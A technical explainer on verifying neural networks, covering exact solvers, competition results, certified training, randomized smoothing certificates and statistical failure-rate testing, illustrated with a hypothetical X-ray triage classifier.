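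(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z)

The solver picks one side of each choice and checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities have a solution. If they do not, it looks for the reason and records it. In the example, setting h1 to 0 leaves y = h2, which is at most 2 and contradicts y > 2.5. The solver records that h1 must be on in any counterexample. By the same reasoning, h2 must be on too. With both on, y = 2·x1 is at most 2, which again contradicts y > 2.5, so no counterexample exists. An early tool of this kind was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017. The newer NeuralSAT combines this learning from contradictions with approximate bounds.

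A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input between −2 and 2, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

If a = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The solver can then maximize y. It typically starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. Adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the straight line from before. The first bound on y is therefore 3, and the solver tightens it by fixing a at 0 or 1 for one unit after another, much like branch and bound.

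The numbers 2 and −2 in the constraints come from interval bounds. If the engineer had known only that z lies between −10 and 10, the straight line would have been h ≤ 0.5z + 5 and the first bound on y would have been 11. Tight initial bounds therefore help solvers a lot, and most leading tools combine several of these techniques.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

A network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Good bounds eliminate most of these combinations in practice. But finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class NP, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

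NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network on it. The counterexample must also be writable with reasonably few digits, which holds here. It is less obvious that the problem is NP-hard. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits Katz and colleagues with the 2017 proof, which turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network.

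The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C" and requires a choice of true or false for each letter that satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the only choice that breaks the example condition is A = 0, B = 1, C = 0, and ReLU(B − A − C) equals 1 for that choice and 0 for the other seven. A network can add up one such unit for every condition, and the total is 0 exactly when all the conditions are satisfied. The network's inputs may also be fractions, so it needs a second output to rule them out. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so summing it over all letters gives 0 only when no input is a fraction.

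The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody has managed to do in decades of research. But this result is about the worst case, and gives little indication of how hard a particular trained network is to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 letters and known answers, and four tools solved all of them.

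### Cheap methods before expensive ones

The Airbus engineers Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues measured how much the order of methods matters. Their network, a fast substitute for a physical simulation, predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads and has two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs each. The property holds if varying each load by up to 5% never changes any predicted stress by more than 5%, or by more than 1 unit if the stress is small.

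One experiment checked 1,000 test points in three stages. A quick attack, which follows the network's gradient towards worse outputs, found counterexamples at 442 points in 10.7 seconds. CROWN then proved the property at 554 of the remaining 558 in about 2 seconds, and a mixed-integer solver proved it at the last 4 in about 4 seconds. The sequence took 16.6 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for the solver alone. For a version of the network trained for longer, the first two stages left 23 points for the solver, and the sequence took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the solver alone.

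The three stages complement each other because an attack can only refute a property and CROWN can only prove it. The solver can do both but is slow, so it is best used only on the points the other two leave undecided. This arrangement seems the obvious choice for a sandbox with a few months of supervised work, and Airbus has published the code.

The network violated the property at more than 44% of the test points. Ducoffe and colleagues point out that the networks were research prototypes and that the limits in the property may be too strict. Longer training made the proofs slower but did not make the predictions more stable. The proofs cover the neighbourhoods of 1,000 points, not the whole range of loads between them.

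### What the tools could do in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track of the 2025 edition had 16 groups of problems. In 2026 the main track had 24 groups with 3,373 problems, and 13 tools took part.

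α,β-CROWN came first, having settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and refuted it in 1,182. The team behind it, which Huan Zhang leads at the University of Illinois, had already won for the fourth year in a row in 2024, as Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported. Second place went to Vibecheck with 3,108 problems. A team at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT settled 2,679 problems and NeuralSAT 2,637.

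The 94% flatters the field a little. Almost a third of all problems come from one group, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (the constants that training adjusts). Without that group, the share for α,β-CROWN is 91%. The results also differ a great deal between groups, as these examples show:

| Problems | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
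|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
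| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

*Results of α,β-CROWN, from Ladner and colleagues.*

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is more than a thousand times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The number of ReLUs that stay undecided over the perturbation set matters more, and it depends on how many inputs vary and by how much. It also depends on how the network is written. Another group in the competition contains networks that the proposers rewrote to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the proofs harder.

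The proposers selected the problems, so these shares do not predict what a firm would achieve on its own images. For the small photos, they removed images that plain CROWN could handle, so a random sample would have been easier. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs one attack, then CROWN and the version of CROWN with adjustable slopes. It settled 46% of all problems, and 149 of 150 in a malware-detection group. A firm in a sandbox could try something similar before investing in a more complicated tool.

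The size of the perturbations also matters. In a group on indoor robots, three tools settled 99 of 100 problems about a moving camera, but the movements were smaller than those of a camera on any real robot, for example a shift of one hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. An industrial group from Collins Aerospace is more encouraging. Its networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, and its properties either allow between 2 and 16 readings to vary by 5% to 40% or require the estimate to move in the right direction. Seven tools settled all 62 problems.

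In the traffic-sign group, the tools found counterexamples but did not prove any property. These networks restrict most of their constants to +1 or −1 to save computing power, and the output of their units jumps from one value to another instead of changing continuously like a ReLU's.

Memory is another limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), standard implementations of CROWN need to hold large tables for the whole network on one graphics processor. Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors. This should allow larger networks, but it does not make the bounds tighter.

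### Training a network to be easier to verify

Ordinary training optimizes only for correct outputs and does not keep the bounds tight. Certified training adds the bounds to the objective. At each step, the computer calculates the range of outputs for a small box around each training image and adjusts the network so that even the worst output in that range is acceptable.

In the worked example, the network y = h1 + h2 has a true maximum of 2, but intervals give a bound of 4. For y = 2·ReLU(x1), the maximum is also 2 and intervals give exactly 2, so training on interval bounds favours the second network. But the two networks compute different functions. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. If x2 carries useful information, the second network will be less accurate.

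Many methods soften this effect by mixing two objectives, the worst output that an attack finds, which is too optimistic, and the worst output within the interval bounds, which is too pessimistic. Kaulen used a method of this type, MTL-IBP, to train six image classifiers for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report the results for 10,000 test images per network. Here ε is the largest change in any pixel, and an image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proves that no allowed change alters the label:

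| Images, ε and network | Correct | Certified | Unknown after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and good networks without certified training classify more than 95% of them correctly. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points at ε = 2/255 and by almost forty at 8/255. The 2% limit in the sorter's brightness property is about 5/255. If every pixel may vary independently, a firm should expect a substantial loss of accuracy, although figures for small photos do not apply directly to X-rays. For a sorter, lower accuracy can mean missed patients. Certifying against uniform brightness shifts, a much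 smaller set of changes, may not reduce accuracy at all.

The wider network may be more robust than the standard one at ε = 2/255, although it looks less robust in the table. If all of its "unknown" cases were robust, its share would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the standard network. The verifier may have been too slow to show this. Verification can take a long time, since one machine would need more than 16 days to run 1,433 problems one after another at 1,000 seconds each.

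### Transformers and large language models

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In every layer, components called attention heads update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. A head calculates a score for each token, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

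Both steps are difficult for a verifier. The scores are products of two quantities that depend on the same input. If q can lie between −1 and 1, then q·q lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and a tool that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Such a tool must allow for the first two both being 0.5, so it cannot prove that the first is larger. But because the weights add up to 1, they can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

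Researchers are finding better bounds for such cases. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) start from a range for every score and prove that the worst weighted average occurs when each score is at one end of its range. With 1,000 tokens, that would leave 2^1,000 combinations, but they also prove that only about a thousand need checking once the tokens are sorted by their effect on the result. No method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. They tested their method on small image classifiers with attention.

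The transformers in the 2026 competition were small too. They had two or three layers and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 200 properties allowed each pixel to change by no more than 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. A tool named ACT returned "holds" for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so they warn that the problems may fail to expose unsound tools.

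Zhang and colleagues worked with much larger models, versions of the 2019 language model GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They mostly certified the behaviour of attention heads, not the text the model produces. Typically, they certified that a head still gives the most weight to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. This can reveal differences between heads that earlier researchers had put in the same category. One such head was certified on all 60 test sentences, and another on only one.

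Two features of this work limit what it could prove about a product. First, the changes to the embeddings were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the perturbation set around a sentence contains no other sentence that a user could type. Second, beyond the first layer, the method estimates part of its approximation error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 checks and regard all their certificates as sound, but an estimate from samples is weaker than a proof. On the larger model, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of the cases, while a search for counterexamples showed that the property could hold in at most 90.9%.

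Nobody can currently prove that a large language model gives an acceptable answer to every prompt. One obstacle is the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,000. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can only run the model and observe its answers would, in the worst case, have to try every one of them. A verifier that uses the model's internal structure can cover many inputs at once, but its bounds would have to stay tight through dozens of layers and billions of parameters. The model also takes each token it produces as further input, so the approximation errors build up over the length of the answer. Any verifier would also need a formal definition of an acceptable answer.

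*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends restricting the inputs to a structured set, such as all sentences that follow a given grammar, so that a tool can handle the set without listing its members. It argues against trying to make certificates easier by building a model whose output responds only weakly to any change in its input. Bounds on that response become too pessimistic when multiplied over many layers, and they prevent an attention head from concentrating on one token, which many tasks require.

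A developer can also verify a small network that works alongside the language model, as in the competition's safeNLP problems. One of the two safeNLP networks recognises when a user wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units classifies. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning and computed the smallest box that contained all their embeddings. α,β-CROWN settled each of the 1,080 problems in under 20 seconds and found counterexamples in 61% of them.

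These answers apply only to the small network. The language model that produces the 30 numbers is unverified, so rewording the same question may give numbers outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also be a combination of numbers that no sentence would generate.

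## Robustness certificates that hold with a stated confidence

A firm whose network is too large for an absolute proof can still get a guarantee about individual inputs. In randomized smoothing, an engineer runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of one image, counts the answers, and calculates how far the image could change before the majority answer might change. The result holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because it is based on random samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the formula that later work builds on.

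### A majority vote over noisy copies

Take the X-ray sorter, with the answers "urgent" and "normal", as the base classifier f. The engineer adds a separate random number to each of the 50,176 pixels, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), and runs f on the noisy image. Repeating this with fresh noise shows which answer is the most frequent. The smoothed classifier g is defined by that answer:

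g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + noise)

With σ = 0.25, the noise in a typical pixel is about a quarter of the distance from black to white, far more than any change an attacker would hope to hide. Two slightly different images therefore produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies, and f outputs "urgent" about equally often for both.

Let p be the probability that f answers "urgent" for a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, g answers "urgent" for x and for every image within the Euclidean distance

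R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

### Why the answer cannot change within the radius

Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance D, so that the noisy copies scatter around a new centre. The engineer knows only that f returns "normal" for 1% of the copies around the old centre. In the worst case, that 1% consists of the points with the highest ratio of probability around the new centre to probability around the old one. Both distributions have the same shape, so this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, and it grows with that distance. The worst possible f therefore returns "normal" everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the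 shift, and "urgent" everywhere before it.

Only the position along the shift now matters, and the noise in that direction is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For 99% of the copies to lie before the wall, it must stand 2.33σ, or 0.58, from the old centre. Shifting the image by D brings the centre closer to the wall, and the share of "urgent" answers becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

For D = 0.3 this share is still 87%. It falls to 50% at D = 0.58, and beyond that the majority can change. R is the distance to the wall. Any other f with the same p gives at least as many "urgent" answers after the shift, so the formula holds for every network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, although a real network may well stay stable beyond that radius.

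With more than two labels, the radius can also take account of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most probable label and p_B is that of the second most probable. If p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, this formula gives 0.19, whereas the simpler one gives 0.06. To use it, the engineer has to bound several probabilities at once, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a less conservative way to do so.

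### How the sample size limits the radius

For a large network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority answer, then 100,000 new ones to count how often f gives it. They use new copies because counting the first 100 again would bias the result towards the answer chosen from them. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns the count into a lower bound on p that is too high with a probability of at most α (alpha), usually 0.001. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the answer "urgent", the lower bound is 0.990. Using this bound in place of p in the radius formula again gives 0.58. If the lower bound is one half or less, there is no certificate.

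Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce a unanimous vote with a probability below α. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, which limits R to 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The limit is 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 1.09 with a million.

Results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) show this limit. The tests used 10,000 copies of each small photo from CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, a model from earlier work classified 35.3% of the photos correctly with a certified radius of 0.75, and none with a radius of 1.0. Raising σ to 1.0 increased the share at radius 1.0 to 19.3% but reduced accuracy on unaltered photos from 86.6% to 48.0%.

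### What a certificate covers

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, so a firm that certifies g and then ships f has no certificate for its product. The product has to add the noise and take the vote, although it can use fewer copies than the certification did. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photo for a vote over 100 copies. Their procedure abstains when the majority is unclear, which happened for 12% of photos with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause an abstention with a change inside the certified radius that pushes the vote close to even. The sorter would need a rule for such cases, for example that a radiologist looks at the image first.

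The 99.9% confidence accounts for the randomness of the noise samples used in certification. If the engineer certified the same image repeatedly, on average at most one run in a thousand would report a radius that is too large. This differs from the sorter's failure rate in the hospital, and a certified answer can still be medically wrong. The confidence also applies to each image separately. Among 500 certificates, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 39%. Dividing α by 500 gives 99.9% confidence in all of them together and only lowers the limit on the radius from 0.95 to 0.91.

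Each radius applies to one X-ray, so the next patient's image needs its own certificate. The product can calculate one during use if there is time. That certificate also means that if someone has already altered the image by less than the radius, g would have given the same answer for the original.

### Results on large photographs

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test photos that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0 on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. No other certified method worked on photos of that size at the time. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8 out of 255 levels in each of 1,000 pixel values.

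The base classifier has to recognise very noisy photos, so they trained it on noisy ones. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead puts a ready-made denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. But the denoiser sometimes returns a picture that differs from the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on the cases where these differences mislead it most. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to denoise and classify in a single step. Sun and colleagues chose σ separately for each photo.

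| Work | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 67%, 57% | 100,000 |
| *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* | 71.1% | 54.3% | 82.8%, 77.1% | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 77.4% | 100,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 79% | 10,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 74.0% | 10,000 |

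*ImageNet results. Two accuracy figures mean that the two radii come from models with different noise levels.*

The 74% is the highest figure, but it comes from only 100 photos, so chance alone could move it by about nine percentage points either way. The classifier also matters. The 2022 method scored 71% at radius 0.5 in its own paper, but with other classifiers it scored 62% when Hedayatnia and colleagues ran it and 61% when Lei and colleagues did. Choosing σ per photo helps mainly at large radii. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their per-photo method up to radius 1.5 but could not certify anything at 2.0, where their method reached 17%.

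Certifying one photo took 110 seconds in 2019. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 photos in the usual test set takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, as *RRISE* (2026) also reports. Lei and colleagues' best model needed 101 seconds per photo on newer hardware. A smaller one took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and still reached 62.6% at radius 0.5. The slowest method they compared took 52 minutes per photo to reach 64.6%.

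### Brightness, rotation and other physical changes

A radius of 0.58 is of little use for the sorter's brightness property because it covers a uniform shift of only 0.26%. A 2% shift has a Euclidean size of about 4.5. Covering it would require a σ of about 1.2, which is larger than the whole range from black to white, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label.

The engineer can instead randomise the brightness by giving each copy a single random shift, the same for all its pixels, from a normal distribution with σ = 0.01. Two brightness shifts add up, just as noise and an attacker's change do, so the same proof applies. A lower bound of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.023, which covers every uniform shift of up to 2.3%. The network only has to handle slightly lighter and darker X-rays. For the proof to hold, the software must apply both shifts before it cuts off values below black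 or above white, because otherwise the shifts would not add up exactly.

Rotation angles add up too, so random rotations with σ = 3° and a lower bound of 0.99 would cover turns of up to 7°. However, software has to interpolate when it rotates a grid of pixels, so turning an image by 2° and then 3° gives a slightly different result from turning it by 5°. A valid certificate has to include a bound on this error. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists published methods for rotation, translation and a wider range of changes to an image's content.

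The noise need not follow a bell curve, because the proof only compares how probable each noisy copy is before and after the change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this to certify a model against tampering with the labels in its training data. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) derives a joint certificate for inputs that mix measurements with discrete values.

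### Objections to the method

*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic alternative, argues that even an error probability below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. The first claim is a matter of judgement, but the second seems overstated. If all copies agree, lowering the error probability α from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies to certify the same radius.

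The amount of computation is a more serious objection. The firm can do the demanding certification once, in the sandbox, but the product still has to run the network perhaps a hundred times per input. A one-second delay for those runs is acceptable in a hospital worklist but may be too long for a camera that stops a robot arm.

Several shortcuts reduce computation by weakening the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) predicts the radius instead of sampling, and its predictions were too large for about a fifth of the test images. *RRISE* calibrates such predictions so that, with high probability, a chosen share of them is valid, which is weaker than certifying each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once, approximates its response to noise with a linear formula and samples from the approximation.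 This method was up to 494 times faster on small devices. Its confidence bound covers the sampling but not the error of the approximation, although the paper calls the guarantee formal.

Changes to the vote can also break the proof. If σ depends on the image, an altered image may get a different σ, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case where this makes the certificate false. Sun and colleagues avoid this by certifying the choice of σ as well. Another variant discards doubtful copies before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) checked a published theorem for this variant and found that the theorem used vote shares among the remaining copies, while its proof used shares of all copies. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies remain and 594 of them are "urgent". Ignoring sampling error, the 99% share of remaining copies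 gives a radius of 0.58 at σ = 0.25, but the shares of all copies, 59.4% for "urgent" and 0.6% for any other label, give only 0.34.

Noise also hides detail. If the 1.5% brighter line that reveals the collapsed lung covers 200 pixels, removing it changes the image by a distance of only 0.21. A certified radius of 0.58 around this X-ray would therefore prove that the smoothed sorter gives the same answer without the line.

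The last objection concerns images with many pixels. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calculates for a simple geometric model that the largest radius shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and that too much noise makes a narrow class disappear. Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages every 16 pixels into one and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can take four times the σ and get four times the radius. But the same uniform brightness shift is also four times as long in the larger image, so the certificate covers the same range of shifts.

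### Components that suit a sandbox trial

The method suits a classifier that chooses among a few fixed answers, has time to run repeatedly, and has a safe fallback when the vote is unclear. The features that decide the answer must also remain recognisable after noise is added. A network that recognises which body part an X-ray shows would be a better first candidate than one that detects hairline fractures. Another possible candidate is an intrusion detector that uses numerical measurements of network traffic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certified such a detector and then attacked it, and the share of inputs that withstood the attacks was always above the certified accuracy. This comparison is somewhat generous because the share that withstood the attacks excludes inputs the detector misclassified before any attack.

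A competent authority could repeat the certification without seeing the model's parameters, because the calculation uses only the model's answers, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. It would need the exact noise settings, the number of copies, α and the rule for abstentions, so the sandbox plan should include them.

The plan should also call for certified accuracy at a radius that matters for the use, together with accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a model that always gives the same answer gets a certificate at every radius for each input where that answer is correct. The average certified radius over a test set is a poor substitute. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier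 can make this average arbitrarily large, and finds that training methods have raised it while making models less robust on difficult images.

For a small network with few inputs, such as the one for aircraft collision avoidance, an absolute proof is available and gives a stronger guarantee. The method is also a poor fit for a model that writes free text, because there is no fixed set of answers to vote on.

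## Estimating failure rates from tests

Proofs and smoothing certificates cover images close to one X-ray. A hospital also needs to know how often the sorter will fail in a year of ordinary work. A firm can estimate this by running the sorter on a sample of realistic X-rays and counting the failures. This gives little information about any single image, but it works for a model of any size or type, including one that writes text, as long as somebody can judge whether each output is acceptable.

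### When every test passes

Suppose the sorter fails with probability p on an X-ray that the firm picks at random from those it will meet in use. If the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. As with a unanimous vote over noisy copies, the 95% bound is the value of p at which this result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, hence p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

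After n passes and no failures, the firm can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n, or with 99% confidence that it is below about 4.6/n. For n = 2,995, the exact 95% bound is just under 1 in 1,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives matching figures for industrial safety software.

Like the 99.9% of a smoothing certificate, the 95% describes the procedure. It is not the probability that this particular sorter is good enough, though it is commonly misread that way. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) warns against this misreading. The report comes from a joint project of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software.

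If one test fails, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

For p = 0.001, this gives about 4,740 tests. The firm should choose between the two plans before it starts. If it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,740, a sorter with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass and will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

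The bound also depends on which images are counted. The hypothetical exit report described earlier recorded no missed urgent cases among 10,000 images, which puts the upper bound on missed urgent cases at 0.03% of all images. But if only 500 of those images were urgent, the upper bound on the share of urgent cases missed is 0.6%, twenty times higher. The second bound is the relevant one for a patient with an urgent condition such as a collapsed lung.

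### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

For software that runs continuously, engineers usually state the limit per hour of operation. Showing that software meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of running a single copy.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli turned this arithmetic into a general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for its first failure would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also examined several ways around the problem.

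Developers could repair each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first repair and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy reduces the testing needed to establish a low failure rate only if the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than it predicts. The same limit applies to a vote among several neural networks, especially if they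 learned from the same data.

Testing can also run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second per test could reach the target in 16 days. The X-ray sorter is closer to this case than to a flight controller with ten inputs a second. But someone still has to check whether each answer is correct. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million requires three million X-rays, and labelling them at a minute each would take one radiologist roughly 30 working years.

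The argument concerns extreme reliability and does not rule out more moderate claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that testing can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He also argues that it can reveal opportunities to reduce risk that a firm would miss if it only followed a standard. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 seems a realistic goal for a sandbox project of a few months if the labelled images already exist.

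### Independent tests and representative samples

Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a reliability level. This generally fails because the formula relies on assumptions that a long list of passed tests does not establish.

Test results are not independent when the inputs resemble each other. Three thousand video frames at 30 frames per second show only 100 seconds of one flight. According to Cima and colleagues, an error caused by an isolated quirk of the model may disappear in the next frame. But a model that had too little training data for the scene will probably fail on the next frame too. Or suppose the 10,000 X-rays come from 2,000 patients with five images each. If the sorter tends to pass or fail on all five of a patient's images, the firm has closer to 2,000 tests than 10,000, and the bound rises from 0.03%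 to 0.15%.

The sample also has to match the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines it by dividing all inputs into K groups and giving each group a probability p_k. If the component fails on a share f_k of the inputs in group k, the overall failure rate is

p_1·f_1 + p_2·f_2 + … + p_K·f_K

The rate can therefore change even if the model stays the same, as it did when the speech recogniser processed speech from more men than planned. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

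A single test result can hide such a difference. Suppose hospital A takes 1% of its X-rays with a portable machine, so 30 of the 2,995 test images come from it. A sorter that fails on 9.5% of portable images, and on no others, still has a 5% chance of passing all 30. Its failure rate at hospital A is 0.095%, so the claim of less than 1 in 1,000 is true there. At hospital B, which uses the portable machine for 30% of its images, the same sorter's failure rate is almost 3%.

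Cima and colleagues mention that changes in image conditions were among the problems Google and its partners noted when they moved their system for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from development into real-world use. In another case, a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures showed a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a cone-like part.

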